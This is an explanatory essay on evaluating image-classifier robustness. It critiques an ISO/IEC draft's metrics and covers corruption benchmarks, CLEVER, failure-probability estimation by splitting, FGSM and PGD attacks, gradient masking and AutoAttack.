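ImageNet-C is also dated. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended it for networks that had not trained on its corruptions, and asked researchers to state whether theirs had. Many networks now learn from huge collections of web images, which already include many blurred and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that high scores may therefore reflect familiarity with the corruptions rather than an ability to cope with new ones. They built a replacement from six deliberately unusual distortions, such as rebuilding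 a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Among nine networks trained on web images, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 points on this set, compared with about 10 on other common tests of unfamiliar data. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

A product test can reasonably include conditions that the network was trained on. Cars are driven in fog, so a manufacturer should train its network on fog, and a good result on realistic fog is useful evidence however the network achieved it. The result doesn't indicate how the network will handle conditions that nobody foresaw. LAION-C is better suited to testing that, though its mosaics reveal little about performance in bad weather. ImageNet-C remains in wide use, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, lists it beside sets of natural images such as sketches, cartoons and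 photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

### Tests that need no correct answers

Accuracy tests need labeled data. Metamorphic testing avoids this need by checking how the output changes when the input changes in a known way. For example, a program that judges whether customer reviews are positive should give the same answer after a tester adds a random web address to the end of a review. The score is the share of cases that fail.

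The ISO/IEC draft's main example is CheckList, a method for testing language software introduced by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) in *Beyond Accuracy*. CheckList combines a table of language abilities, which helps testers think of cases, with software that generates many cases quickly. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three types of test. A *minimum functionality test* uses simple examples of one behaviour, which need an expected answer. An *invariance test* changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typing error. A *directional expectation test* changes the input in a way that should shift the answer in a particular direction. For example, adding a positive phrase to a review should not make the program much less confident that the review is positive.

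These tests are good at finding bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues gave CheckList to a team responsible for a commercial program of this kind, and the team found new bugs even though it had already tested the program extensively. In a second study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't use it and found almost three times as many bugs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a similar test for images, called ImageNet-P. It consists of sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture changes gradually, for example by sliding, tilting or brightening. The *flip probability* is the share of steps at which the network changes its answer. If it does so at three of 30 steps, its flip probability is 10%.

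An invariance test detects inconsistency, not error. A program passes if it misjudges a review both before and after the typing error is added, but fails if it misjudges only the original. The change must also preserve the meaning, which software can't guarantee. For example, swapping two neighbouring letters can turn "united" into "untied". A high pass rate also covers only the kinds of change tested.

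### Estimating the smallest harmful change

Other scores in the ISO/IEC draft are meant to measure robustness without specifying the perturbation in advance. *Separability metrics* concern the smallest harmful change. The draft's example is a method that uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to estimate how steeply the network's scores change near an input. The method described is CLEVER, but the draft cites SMART, a later framework that does something else.

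To compute a SMART score, the tester attacks the network and mixes the adversarial examples with ordinary test images. The tester then measures how well the classes separate in this mixture by comparing distances between images in the same class with distances between images in different classes. The tester does this once with the correct labels and once with the labels the network assigned. If the network mislabels many attacked images, its classes become mixed up and the two results differ. SMART does not estimate the smallest change to an image that causes an error, and its score will overstate robustness if the attacks are weak.

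CLEVER does give such an estimate. Take the picture of a cat with a margin of 0.8 over "dog". If the margin can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of ℓ2 change, no perturbation shorter than 0.4 can change the answer to "dog". More generally, if L is the steepest slope of the margin anywhere within distance R of the input, the answer cannot change within a distance of:

margin ÷ L, or R if that is smaller

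The tester repeats this for each wrong class and takes the smallest result. With the true value of L, that result would be a proof. But an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 input values in these tests, too many to check every point around it.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore estimate L from a sample. They pick 1,024 random points around the input, compute the slope at each and keep the steepest, and they repeat this 500 times. If the slope has an upper limit, extreme-value theory predicts that the 500 maxima follow a particular curve that ends at that limit. They fit the curve and use its end point as L, which can be higher than any slope in the sample. The method works on large networks and does not depend on any particular attack.

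Weng and colleagues checked the scores against attacks. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.3, the smallest harmful change is at most 0.3, so a score above 0.3 is too high. On two ImageNet networks, the attacks showed that the score was too high for at most 4% of the images. On a third, Inception-v3, it was too high for 15% to 25% of them, depending on which wrong class the attack targeted. Weng and colleagues note that the errors were fairly small. The score may be good enough for a rough comparison, but it can't serve as a safety limit if it is too high for up to one image in four.

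Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error can also be very large. He argued that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He imagined adding a step in front of an ordinary, fragile network that rounds each colour value to one of 255 levels. The network works almost as before and is just as easy to fool. But between two levels, a tiny change to the input has no effect, so the slope is zero at practically every point CLEVER samples. The estimate of L is then zero, and the score rises to its maximum, R.

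CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The resulting function meets the theory's conditions, and he could make the chance of sampling a ramp as small as he liked by narrowing the ramps. He also pointed out that computers round numbers, which can unintentionally flatten slopes, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

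CLEVER's developers, Weng, Zhang and colleagues, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They explained that CLEVER is for evaluators who can see inside the network, and who can therefore spot the rounding step and compute the slopes as if it were not there. They tried this on an ImageNet network with two such steps, one that reduced the number of colour levels and one that applied JPEG compression. For a randomly chosen wrong class, the average score fell from 0.356 without either step to 0.262 and 0.278 with them, so neither step made the network look safer than it was.

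This answers the objection when the evaluator knows what is hiding the slopes and has a suitable substitute. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might work under those conditions. His point about silent failures still holds, because an evaluator cannot tell from a high score alone whether the network is robust or something has flattened the slopes. This problem matters most in certification, where the manufacturer knows the network much better than the evaluator.

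### Curvature

Curvature scores are based on geometry. Photographs of cats occupy only a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and many researchers picture that part as a thin, curved surface, or manifold. The network maps this surface to a surface of outputs. According to the ISO/IEC draft, a network is more robust when its output surface is simpler, because changes in the input then have less influence. The draft cites Bilgin and Sekmen, who estimate curvature from the angles between small flat patches fitted to the data. They evaluated their methods, which need only the training data, on several CIFAR-10 networks.

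A network whose outputs curve sharply may well react unpredictably to small changes, but a network without curvature can also be vulnerable if its outputs change steeply. In the earlier cat example, the margin had a constant slope and therefore no curvature, yet a change of 8/255 per colour value was enough to change the classification from cat to dog. An attacker can also use inputs that lie off the surface formed by natural images.

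ISO/IEC limits the slope and curvature scores to comparisons between networks, but even these comparisons can be wrong. If two networks are equally fragile and only one contains a rounding step, CLEVER will rate that one as far more robust unless the evaluator corrects for the step.

### Entropy and dropout

Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign reversed. A network that gives ten classes 10% each has an entropy of 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten classes, while one that gives one class 99% and another 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits. ISO/IEC suggests that low entropy across all predictions indicates higher robustness. This is plausible because a network is often unsure about inputs close to the decision boundary, where a small change to the input changes the answer.

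However, a manufacturer can lower the entropy without changing a single answer. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog". The usual formula turns a margin of 0.8 into a probability of 69% for "cat", with an entropy of 0.89 bits. If the manufacturer multiplies all the network's scores by ten, the probability rises to 99.97% and the entropy falls below 0.01 bits. The highest score stays the highest for every input, so the same perturbations change the network's answer. The CLEVER score stays the same because the slopes grow tenfold along with the margin.

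Networks can also be very confident when they are wrong. In a 2014 example from Goodfellow and two colleagues, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The wrong answer would look more robust if judged by its entropy. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), a study of ways to rank networks without labelled data, reports that scores based on confidence may work well on ordinary data but get worse under natural distribution shift. Scores that also consider how the predictions spread across the classes agreed best with the true accuracy rankings.

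Monte Carlo dropout tests how stable a network's predictions are. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step of training. The tester leaves it on after training, runs the same input through the network many times and measures how much the predictions vary. If small disturbances inside the network change the answer, the input may lie near the decision boundary. ISO/IEC considers a network robust if the variance is low for most inputs, and notes that the repeated runs take a lot of computing power.

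Dropout disturbs the network at random and leaves the input unchanged, so steady predictions under dropout are weak evidence that the network will resist an input change chosen by an attacker.

The ISO/IEC draft lists entropy and dropout under reliability engineering, where a network passes or fails based on the estimated probability that it violates a robustness property. An entropy of 0.2 bits or a dropout variance of 0.01 is not a probability of failure, and the draft does not explain how to convert either into one. A manufacturer that wanted to use these scores for pass or fail decisions, and not only for comparisons, would have to devise its own conversion.

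## Estimating the probability of failure

The other two methods in the ISO/IEC draft's reliability engineering family estimate the probability of failure directly.

### What the probability refers to

The tester needs a network, a definition of failure and a probability distribution over inputs. For an image classifier, the inputs might be copies of one photograph in which every colour value has moved by a random amount between −8/255 and +8/255, with all amounts equally likely. The network fails on a copy if a wrong class scores at least as high as the true class. The probability of failure, p, is the chance that the network fails on a randomly drawn copy. Because the noise is uniform, p is also the share of permitted changes, by volume, that cause failure.

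*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposed p as a measure of robustness because a yes-or-no answer is of little use when a network is imperfect. Its example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly make some errors, so an attempt to prove that it makes none will fail, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to sell.

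This p is for a single photograph. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) extends the idea to a whole network. One way is to average p over a dataset, but if 99 photographs have a p of zero and the hundredth has a p of 50%, the average is only 0.5%. Another is to count the photographs whose p is below a limit.

Under the ISO/IEC draft, a network passes if p is below the organisation's threshold, called the critical probability. The rule does not specify how many photographs must pass or how certain the tester must be about p, which can only be estimated. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the network fails nine times in 1,000 trials. The estimate of 0.9% is below the threshold, but a network with a true p of 1.5% would have nine or fewer failures about 7% of the time.

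ISO/IEC acknowledges that these methods are "not sound", which means that a network can pass even though some permitted input makes it fail.

### How many clean trials

The simplest method is to draw n random copies, run the network on each and count the failures. If it fails k times, the estimate of p is k/n, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

k/n ± 1.96 × √[(k/n) × (1 − k/n) ÷ n]

With 30 failures in 10,000 trials, the estimate is 0.3% and the interval runs from about 0.19% to 0.41%.

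This formula doesn't work when there are no failures, because the interval then shrinks to exactly zero. A tester can instead calculate a bound from the probability of n trials without a failure, which is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, so n clean trials support the claim that p is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim then requires about 4.7 million trials.

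Unlike an attack result, a confidence bound on the probability of failure can justify passing a network, because random trials have a known chance of missing failures of a given frequency. Randomised smoothing, a certification method, also relies on such bounds.

The 95% applies to a single test planned in advance. If a manufacturer submits 20 versions of a network, each with p exactly at the limit, on average one will pass by luck, so a standard that uses this rule has to count every attempt.

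The trials must also be independent draws from the stated distribution. Three million noisy copies of one photograph support a claim only about that photograph. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so three million frames from a drive through one bank of fog provide far less evidence than three million independent trials.

Measuring a small failure probability takes more work than bounding it. To estimate a probability of one in a million to within 10%, a tester needs about 380 million trials. If the true value is one in a trillion, plain sampling is impractical.

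### Reaching rare failures in stages

Webb and colleagues adapted a technique called multi-level splitting, which dates from 1951. It replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. Each copy of the photograph gets a failure score, which is the true class's margin with the sign reversed, so it is negative while the network is right and reaches zero when it fails. With the settings from their main experiment, the procedure is:

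1. Draw 10,000 random copies of the photograph and compute their failure scores.
2. Find the score that separates the top tenth from the rest. This score is the first level.
3. Discard the copies below the level and replace them with duplicates of the survivors.
4. Give each copy 1,000 small random moves, rejecting any move that would take it below the level. The duplicates spread out and become something close to a fresh random sample of the inputs above the level.
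5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level each time, until the level reaches zero.
6. Multiply the shares of copies that survived each stage.

If one copy in ten survives each of six stages, the probability of failure, p, is one in a million. The process also produces a useful collection of inputs that make the network fail.

Each stage of splitting takes about ten million runs of the network, so estimating a failure probability of one in a million takes about 60 million. Plain sampling needs 380 million runs to estimate that probability to within 10%, but only three million runs without a failure to establish a bound. Splitting saves much more when failures are rarer. At one in a trillion, it needs about 120 million runs, while plain sampling needs three trillion runs without a failure just to establish a bound.

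If no input makes the network fail, the level approaches zero without reaching it, and the procedure never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report p as zero. This result means that the estimated probability is too small to matter, but it does not prove that no input causes a failure.

The first test of the method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had defined 500 properties for it, and formal methods had shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a zero probability of violation for the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest violations even with ten billion samples per property. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling.

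The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate. Its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling where failures were common enough to compare the two, but plain sampling can't be used to check the estimates for rarer failures.

In another experiment, they followed a digit-reading network as it was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its robustness to random changes of up to 0.2 also improved, but at 0.3 its robustness began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data, a difference that a test at one noise level would not have shown.

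Splitting gives an unbiased estimate if the moves in step 4 produce a perfect random sample above each level and the failure scores vary continuously. In practice, the duplicates remain somewhat related, and Webb and colleagues found that high-dimensional images and rare failures needed more moves. The method also needs scores that rise as inputs get closer to failure. If a network outputs only its final answer, every copy it answers correctly gets the same score, so the method can't tell which copies are closer to failure. The search could also miss an isolated pocket of failures surrounded by inputs with safe-looking scores.

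### From an estimate to a pass or fail test

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021), the ISO/IEC draft's other source, specifies the risk of passing a network that should fail, which the draft's rule does not. The tester chooses this risk, for example 1%, and the critical probability.

Their version of splitting can work with as few as two noisy copies of a photograph. At each step, the program discards the copy further from failure and replaces it with a duplicate of the other. It then moves the duplicate randomly a few dozen times, rejecting any move that would take it back to the discarded copy's score. If both copies end up as failures, the network fails the test. If the program reaches a set number of steps first, the network passes.

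Probability theory determines the limit on steps. With N copies, each step lowers the natural logarithm of the remaining probability by 1/N on average. Two copies therefore need about 46 steps to reach one in ten billion, because 2 × ln(10¹⁰) is about 46. Steps vary in size, but their exact distribution is known, so the tester can add a margin. For a risk of 1%, the limit is 64 steps. At 50 runs per step, the test takes about 3,200 runs, whereas plain sampling would need 46 billion trials without a failure to support the same claim. Lowering the critical probability to 10⁻³⁰ raises the limit only to 167 steps.

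The faster test with two copies puts manufacturers at a disadvantage, because it often rejects networks that meet the limit. By the same formula, when the limit is 10⁻³⁰, a network needs a p of about 10⁻⁴⁰ to have a 90% chance of passing. With 20 copies, a p of about 10⁻³³ is enough, but the test takes 1,470 steps.

Tit and colleagues compared their test with ERAN, a program for proving properties of networks. They used 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and set the critical probability at 10⁻⁵⁰.

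| ERAN's result | Cases | Passed the statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Property holds | 107 | 107 |
| Property does not hold | 112 | 9 |
| No decision | 6 | 2 |

The paper attributes the nine false passes to a critical probability that was still too high. If so, the test worked as designed, since a p below 10⁻⁵⁰ meets the limit. That explanation is hard to accept for all nine, because the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. A region that fills 10⁻⁵⁰ of the permitted space must therefore be narrower than about one ten-billionth of the permitted range in at least one direction. It is at least as likely that the search, with two copies and 40 moves per step, missed the failures. All ten runs gave the same results, but a search can get stuck the same way every time. The 1% risk is exact only if every replacement is an independent sample, which a finite number of moves can't ensure.

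Tit and colleagues compared the statistical test with a faster ERAN method on handwritten digits. The ERAN method can prove robustness but not disprove it. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, it certified 22% of cases, while the statistical test passed 85%. The true share of cases with no failure at all lies between these two figures, as with certificates and attacks.

The test also scales to large networks. With a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵, ResNet-50 passed on 81% of 100 ImageNet photographs at a noise limit of 0.02 and on 59% at 0.06. Each photograph took about half a minute and no more than about 1,500 runs. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, uses the network's slopes to guide the sampling. This could save further runs, but the estimate may become less reliable if something flattens the slopes, as CLEVER's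 estimate did.

### The same score under noise and under attack

Even a perfect estimate of p gives little information about attacks because, as in the earlier cat example, an attacker's changes add up while random ones mostly cancel. For example, suppose a network's score is the sum of 3,072 inputs, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and the network fails if the score drops by more than 10. Each input may move by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

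An attacker who knows the weights can lower the score by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, which is nearly ten times the margin, so about a tenth of the allowed change is enough. In an ordinary image file, where colour values come in whole steps of 1/255, changing 2,550 of the values by one step each removes the whole margin.

If each input instead moves by a random amount, chosen uniformly between −8/255 and +8/255, the standard deviation of one move is 8/255 ÷ √3, or about 0.018. The sum of 3,072 independent moves has a standard deviation √3,072 times as large, or about 1.0. A drop of 10 is therefore about ten standard deviations from the average, and the normal approximation gives a probability of about 10⁻²³. The approximation can be poor this far from the average, but for uniform noise the probability is also at most exp(−10² ÷ (2σ²)), where σ is the standard deviation of the sum. This upper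 limit is about 3 × 10⁻²².

At a million random trials per second, the first failure would take about three billion years on average. This network would correctly pass the draft's rule with a critical probability of 10⁻²⁰, but an attacker could make it fail with a change too small to see.

Real networks show the same gap. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) compares 13 ways of training networks, using 229 models and seven datasets. Its term for the probability of a correct answer under random changes is *probabilistic robustness*, which equals 1 − p for a correctly classified image. The table shows three versions of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

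| Training | Correct without noise | Of these, still correct with noise | Correct both times | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| On noisy images | 94.2% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| On attacked images | 83.8% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 46.3% |

Two of the three networks keep more than 97% of their correct answers under noise and none under attack.

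Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on attacked images improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods that target it. They acknowledge that it lowers ordinary accuracy. For a user who faces mild noise and no attacker, the network trained on attacked images gives about nine percentage points fewer correct answers than the ordinary one (fourth column). With noise of up to 0.12, the order reverses, and the attack-trained network is correct both times on about 80% of images, compared with about 45% for the ordinary one.

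The measure also depends on which images are included. Zhang and colleagues include only those that the network classified correctly without noise. They found that the code for an earlier training method also included misclassified images, so a network could be counted as robust when noise left its wrong answer unchanged. A standard that limits p has to specify which images to include.

Researchers have recently moved from measuring probabilistic robustness to training networks for it, and *PRBench* lists four earlier studies with that aim. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) is one of the latest papers on such training.

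### Choosing the noise

A value such as 10⁻²³ depends heavily on the assumed noise. If the random moves in the example were twice as large, the margin would be five standard deviations, and p would rise to about three in ten million.

Noise in real images is often correlated across colour values. Fog, for instance, lightens whole areas at once. Suppose the 3,072 inputs form 64 blocks of 48, the inputs in each block all move together, and their weights have the same sign. The moves within a block then no longer cancel, so the standard deviation of the score rises to about 7 and p rises to about 7%, even though no single input moves further than before. A tester who assumed independent noise would underestimate p by a factor of more than 10²¹.

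Measured differences between noise distributions are smaller because the failures are more common, but they can still change a result. With the noise setting at 0.12, the ordinary network in *PRBench* kept 47% of its correct answers under uniform noise, 31% under Gaussian noise and 30% under Laplace noise, which produces large changes more often. As with corruptions, a manufacturer could choose the most favourable distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk for cases where the distribution is unknown.

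### Claims that testing cannot support

Reliability engineers had this debate about ordinary software long before neural networks became common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered systems whose allowed probability of failure is only 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ for ten hours, the average time to failure is ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

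The 3/n rule leads to the same conclusion. A flight computer that handles ten inputs per second processes 360,000 of them in ten hours. To keep the probability of any failure in that time below about one in a billion, it must fail on at most about 2.8 in 10¹⁵ inputs. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 10¹⁵ trials without a failure, or 34 years at a million trials per second.

Finding and repairing faults does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted trends to data from six programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs. If the trends continued, finding the last bug that needed to be removed would by itself take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Retraining a network after each failure is even less predictable, because it can change answers that used to be right.

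Another idea is to build several systems separately, let them vote and multiply their failure probabilities. This works only if they fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks trained on similar data may well share weaknesses, so a manufacturer would have to measure how often they fail together, which again takes a very long test.

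*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for a time t₀ without failing. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that the system survives a further time t is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is only 50%. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure or already have other strong grounds for confidence. The paper finds that a good development process or a record of similar products adds some confidence, but far too little to meet the strictest requirements.

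Computing has become much cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation now makes far longer tests possible, and they deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But longer tests make other doubts more important, because the test equipment may be faulty or the program that checks the answers may be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the test is invalid, even a quadrillion trials without a failure cannot provide 99.9% confidence.

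Noise tests on photographs avoid part of this difficulty, because the correct answer for the original also applies to its noisy copies as long as the object remains recognisable. Splitting can reach probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁵ in a few thousand runs without contradicting Butler and Finelli, because it needs a distribution that a computer can sample from and a score that shows how close each input is to failure. Uniform noise on a stored photograph meets both conditions. Nobody has a formula for everything that a car's camera will see in ten years of driving, so testers still have to count hours without failure to estimate how likely failures are in actual use.

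### Where a modest probability is enough

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the failure probability p is below that level. For most products, the acceptable level is higher than one in a billion. A machine that sorts fruit might be allowed to misread one item in 1,000 because of sensor noise, and about 3,000 trials on representative items without a misreading would show that it meets this limit.

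Some critical systems also need only moderate reliability. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow safety assessments to assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants relied on separate protection systems for any further reliability they needed. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, provided that the trials resemble real demands. Moderate reliability can also be enough where the existing risk is high. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable machine could improve on human performance.

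The amount of testing needed also depends on how often a system acts. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 days of testing, at a tenth of a second per input, could show that a system with one input a month meets even their strictest requirement. They excluded such systems because they were concerned with real-time control, but many neural networks that read scans or documents make far fewer decisions than a flight computer.

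These arguments all assume that the inputs arise by chance. Webb and colleagues note that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. The manufacturer of a road-sign reader can use p to decide whether the risk from sensor noise is acceptable, but not to determine whether someone could design a sticker that makes the device read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

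## Testing with standard attacks

To find out whether such a sticker is possible, a tester has to search for a harmful change, as an attacker would. The standard searches follow the gradient, which describes how a small change in each input value affects the network's output.

### One step or many

An attack works by increasing a number, usually the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers are trained to minimise. This loss equals −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The loss is 0.37 when p is 69% and 2.30 when p is 10%.

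The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Goodfellow and two colleagues introduced it in their 2014 paper and used it to turn the panda into a gibbon:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x))

Here x is the original image, L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every colour value moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

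Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Despite the name, the attack climbs:

x(k+1) = P[x(k) + α × sign(∇L(x(k)))]

Here α is the step size and P is the projection, which pulls back any value outside the budget or the valid range from 0 to 1. The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget.

A toy network with two inputs and two classes, "cat" and "dog", shows the difference. If u and v are the changes to the two inputs, let the margin for "cat" be:

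0.2 − 2u − v + 30uv

Each input may change by at most 0.1 in either direction. With only two classes, the loss rises whenever the margin falls. At the start, raising either input lowers the margin, so FGSM raises both by 0.1. But the last term cancels the effect, because 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.3 is 0.2 again, and the network still answers "cat". PGD with a step size of 0.04 notices that the slopes have changed and turns:

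| Step | u | v | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.04 | −0.080 |

In the third step, u would have reached 0.12, so the projection cut it back to 0.10. The margin is now negative and the network outputs "dog".

### Why an attack gives only an upper estimate

PGD fails on the same toy network if the tester chooses a step size of 0.2. After projection, the first step raises both inputs by 0.1. The slopes have the opposite sign there, so the second step lowers both inputs to 0.1 below their original values, and the third raises them again. The margin alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 for as long as the attack runs. The tester would count the input as robust, although the smaller steps showed that it isn't.

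A failed attack shows only that no harmful change lay along its path, which is why attack results are upper estimates of robust accuracy.

The settings matter on real networks too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared versions of PGD on 43 defended networks. With cross-entropy loss, the most consistently successful version left an average of 54.84% of images correctly classified. With a loss they designed, the average was 50.47%. Adjusting the step size automatically lowered these averages to 54.00% and 48.53%, so changing the loss made more difference than changing how the step size was set. They also found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so adding more steps does not necessarily make an attack stronger.

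Croce and colleagues give a small demonstration in the instructions for RobustBench. They take 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which a well-known robust network classifies 46 correctly. Ordinary PGD leaves 29 correct, or 58%. A better version of PGD leaves 27, and a second attack with a different loss breaks one more, which brings the figure down to 52%. The network has not changed between these measurements. (Its score on the full test set is 59.53%, which shows how little 50 images can establish.)

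An upper estimate can be very close to the truth. For one small CIFAR-10 network, RobustBench lists 32.64% robust accuracy under attack and 32.24% by mathematical proof, so the attack result is at most 0.4 points too high. For most networks, no proof comes this close, and a tester cannot tell from the attack result alone whether it is too high by half a point or by 50 points.

### Gradient masking

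The largest errors come from gradient masking, which hides the slopes that an attack relies on. A rounding step in front of the network can cause it, as in Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER. Randomness can also cause it, because a network that adds noise to its own calculations produces a different gradient each time. Croce and Hein attacked such networks by averaging 20 gradients at every step.

Very large scores can also cause masking. With two classes, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is the slope of the margin multiplied by −(1 − p). For the cat picture with a margin of 0.8, 1 − p is 31%. If the manufacturer multiplies all the network's scores by 200, the margin becomes 160 and 1 − p shrinks to about 10⁻⁷⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves. As in the entropy example, the network is as easy to fool as before.

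Croce and Hein found gradient masking in a published CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Almost all of its gradient values were zero, and it still classified 79.67% of the images correctly under an attack on the cross-entropy loss. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD much more effective, and a combination of attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. The network's developers had reported 43.17%, so the masking had not misled them, but it could easily mislead someone who relied on a single standard attack.

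Gradient masking can be unintentional. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review combined with testing software, reports that TRADES, a well-established method for training robust networks, can mask gradients under certain settings, such as particular batch sizes and learning rates.

Several signs suggest that an attack is failing. One is a gradient with many zeros. Another is that attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them, since an attacker with more information should not do worse. Croce and Hein saw this in a 2020 defence called k-winners-take-all. One gradient-based attack failed on every image and two others left 32% and 40% of images correctly classified, while a random search left only 20%. Very different results from two loss functions are also suspicious, as is an attack that works best with extremely large steps. Finally, the attack is failing if accuracy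 levels off well above zero as the tester raises the budget, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole picture.

Talluri's software automates one such check by measuring whether an attack has stopped at a point where following the gradient makes no further progress. Talluri reports that 92% of the cases the software flagged did involve masking. This figure comes from the tool's own developer and does not count the masked networks that the check missed, which would pass certification undetected.

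### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that the result would no longer depend on the tester's choice of settings. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

The first is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. It begins with a step size of twice the budget to explore widely. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.

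The second uses the same search with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), "logits" being the network's raw scores. In its basic form, for an image that the network classifies correctly, the loss is:

−(true class's score − best wrong score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

If "cat" scores 4.1, "dog" 3.3 and "bird" 2.1, the result is −0.8 ÷ 2.0, or −0.4. Multiplying every score by 200 leaves it at −0.4, so large scores cannot make the slopes vanish. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

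The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the network's scores, so hidden gradients do not stop it. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

Using the four attacks together makes up for the weaknesses of each. Across the networks in the 2020 study, the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 percentage points worse than the best of the four, Square Attack up to 70, FAB up to 59 and the DLR attack up to 12.

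The study re-tested 49 networks that do not use randomness, all from recently published defence papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In the one exception, the original figure was 0.03 points lower, but it came from an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. In nine further tests of randomised defences, AutoAttack always gave a lower figure than the original paper, by more than 10 points in seven. Some of the original papers had tested only part of the test set, which could explain the small differences but not the large ones.

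The new scores also changed the ranking. A 2018 method, which trains the network on images attacked with PGD, fell from a published score of 47.04% on CIFAR-10 to 44.04%. A 2019 method fell from 58.6% to 29.35%, so a buyer who compared the two papers would have chosen the weaker network.

These results reflect the field in 2020. AutoAttack has since become the usual test, so recent papers rarely contain the errors it was built to expose. Croce and Hein described it as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

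### RobustBench and its best scores

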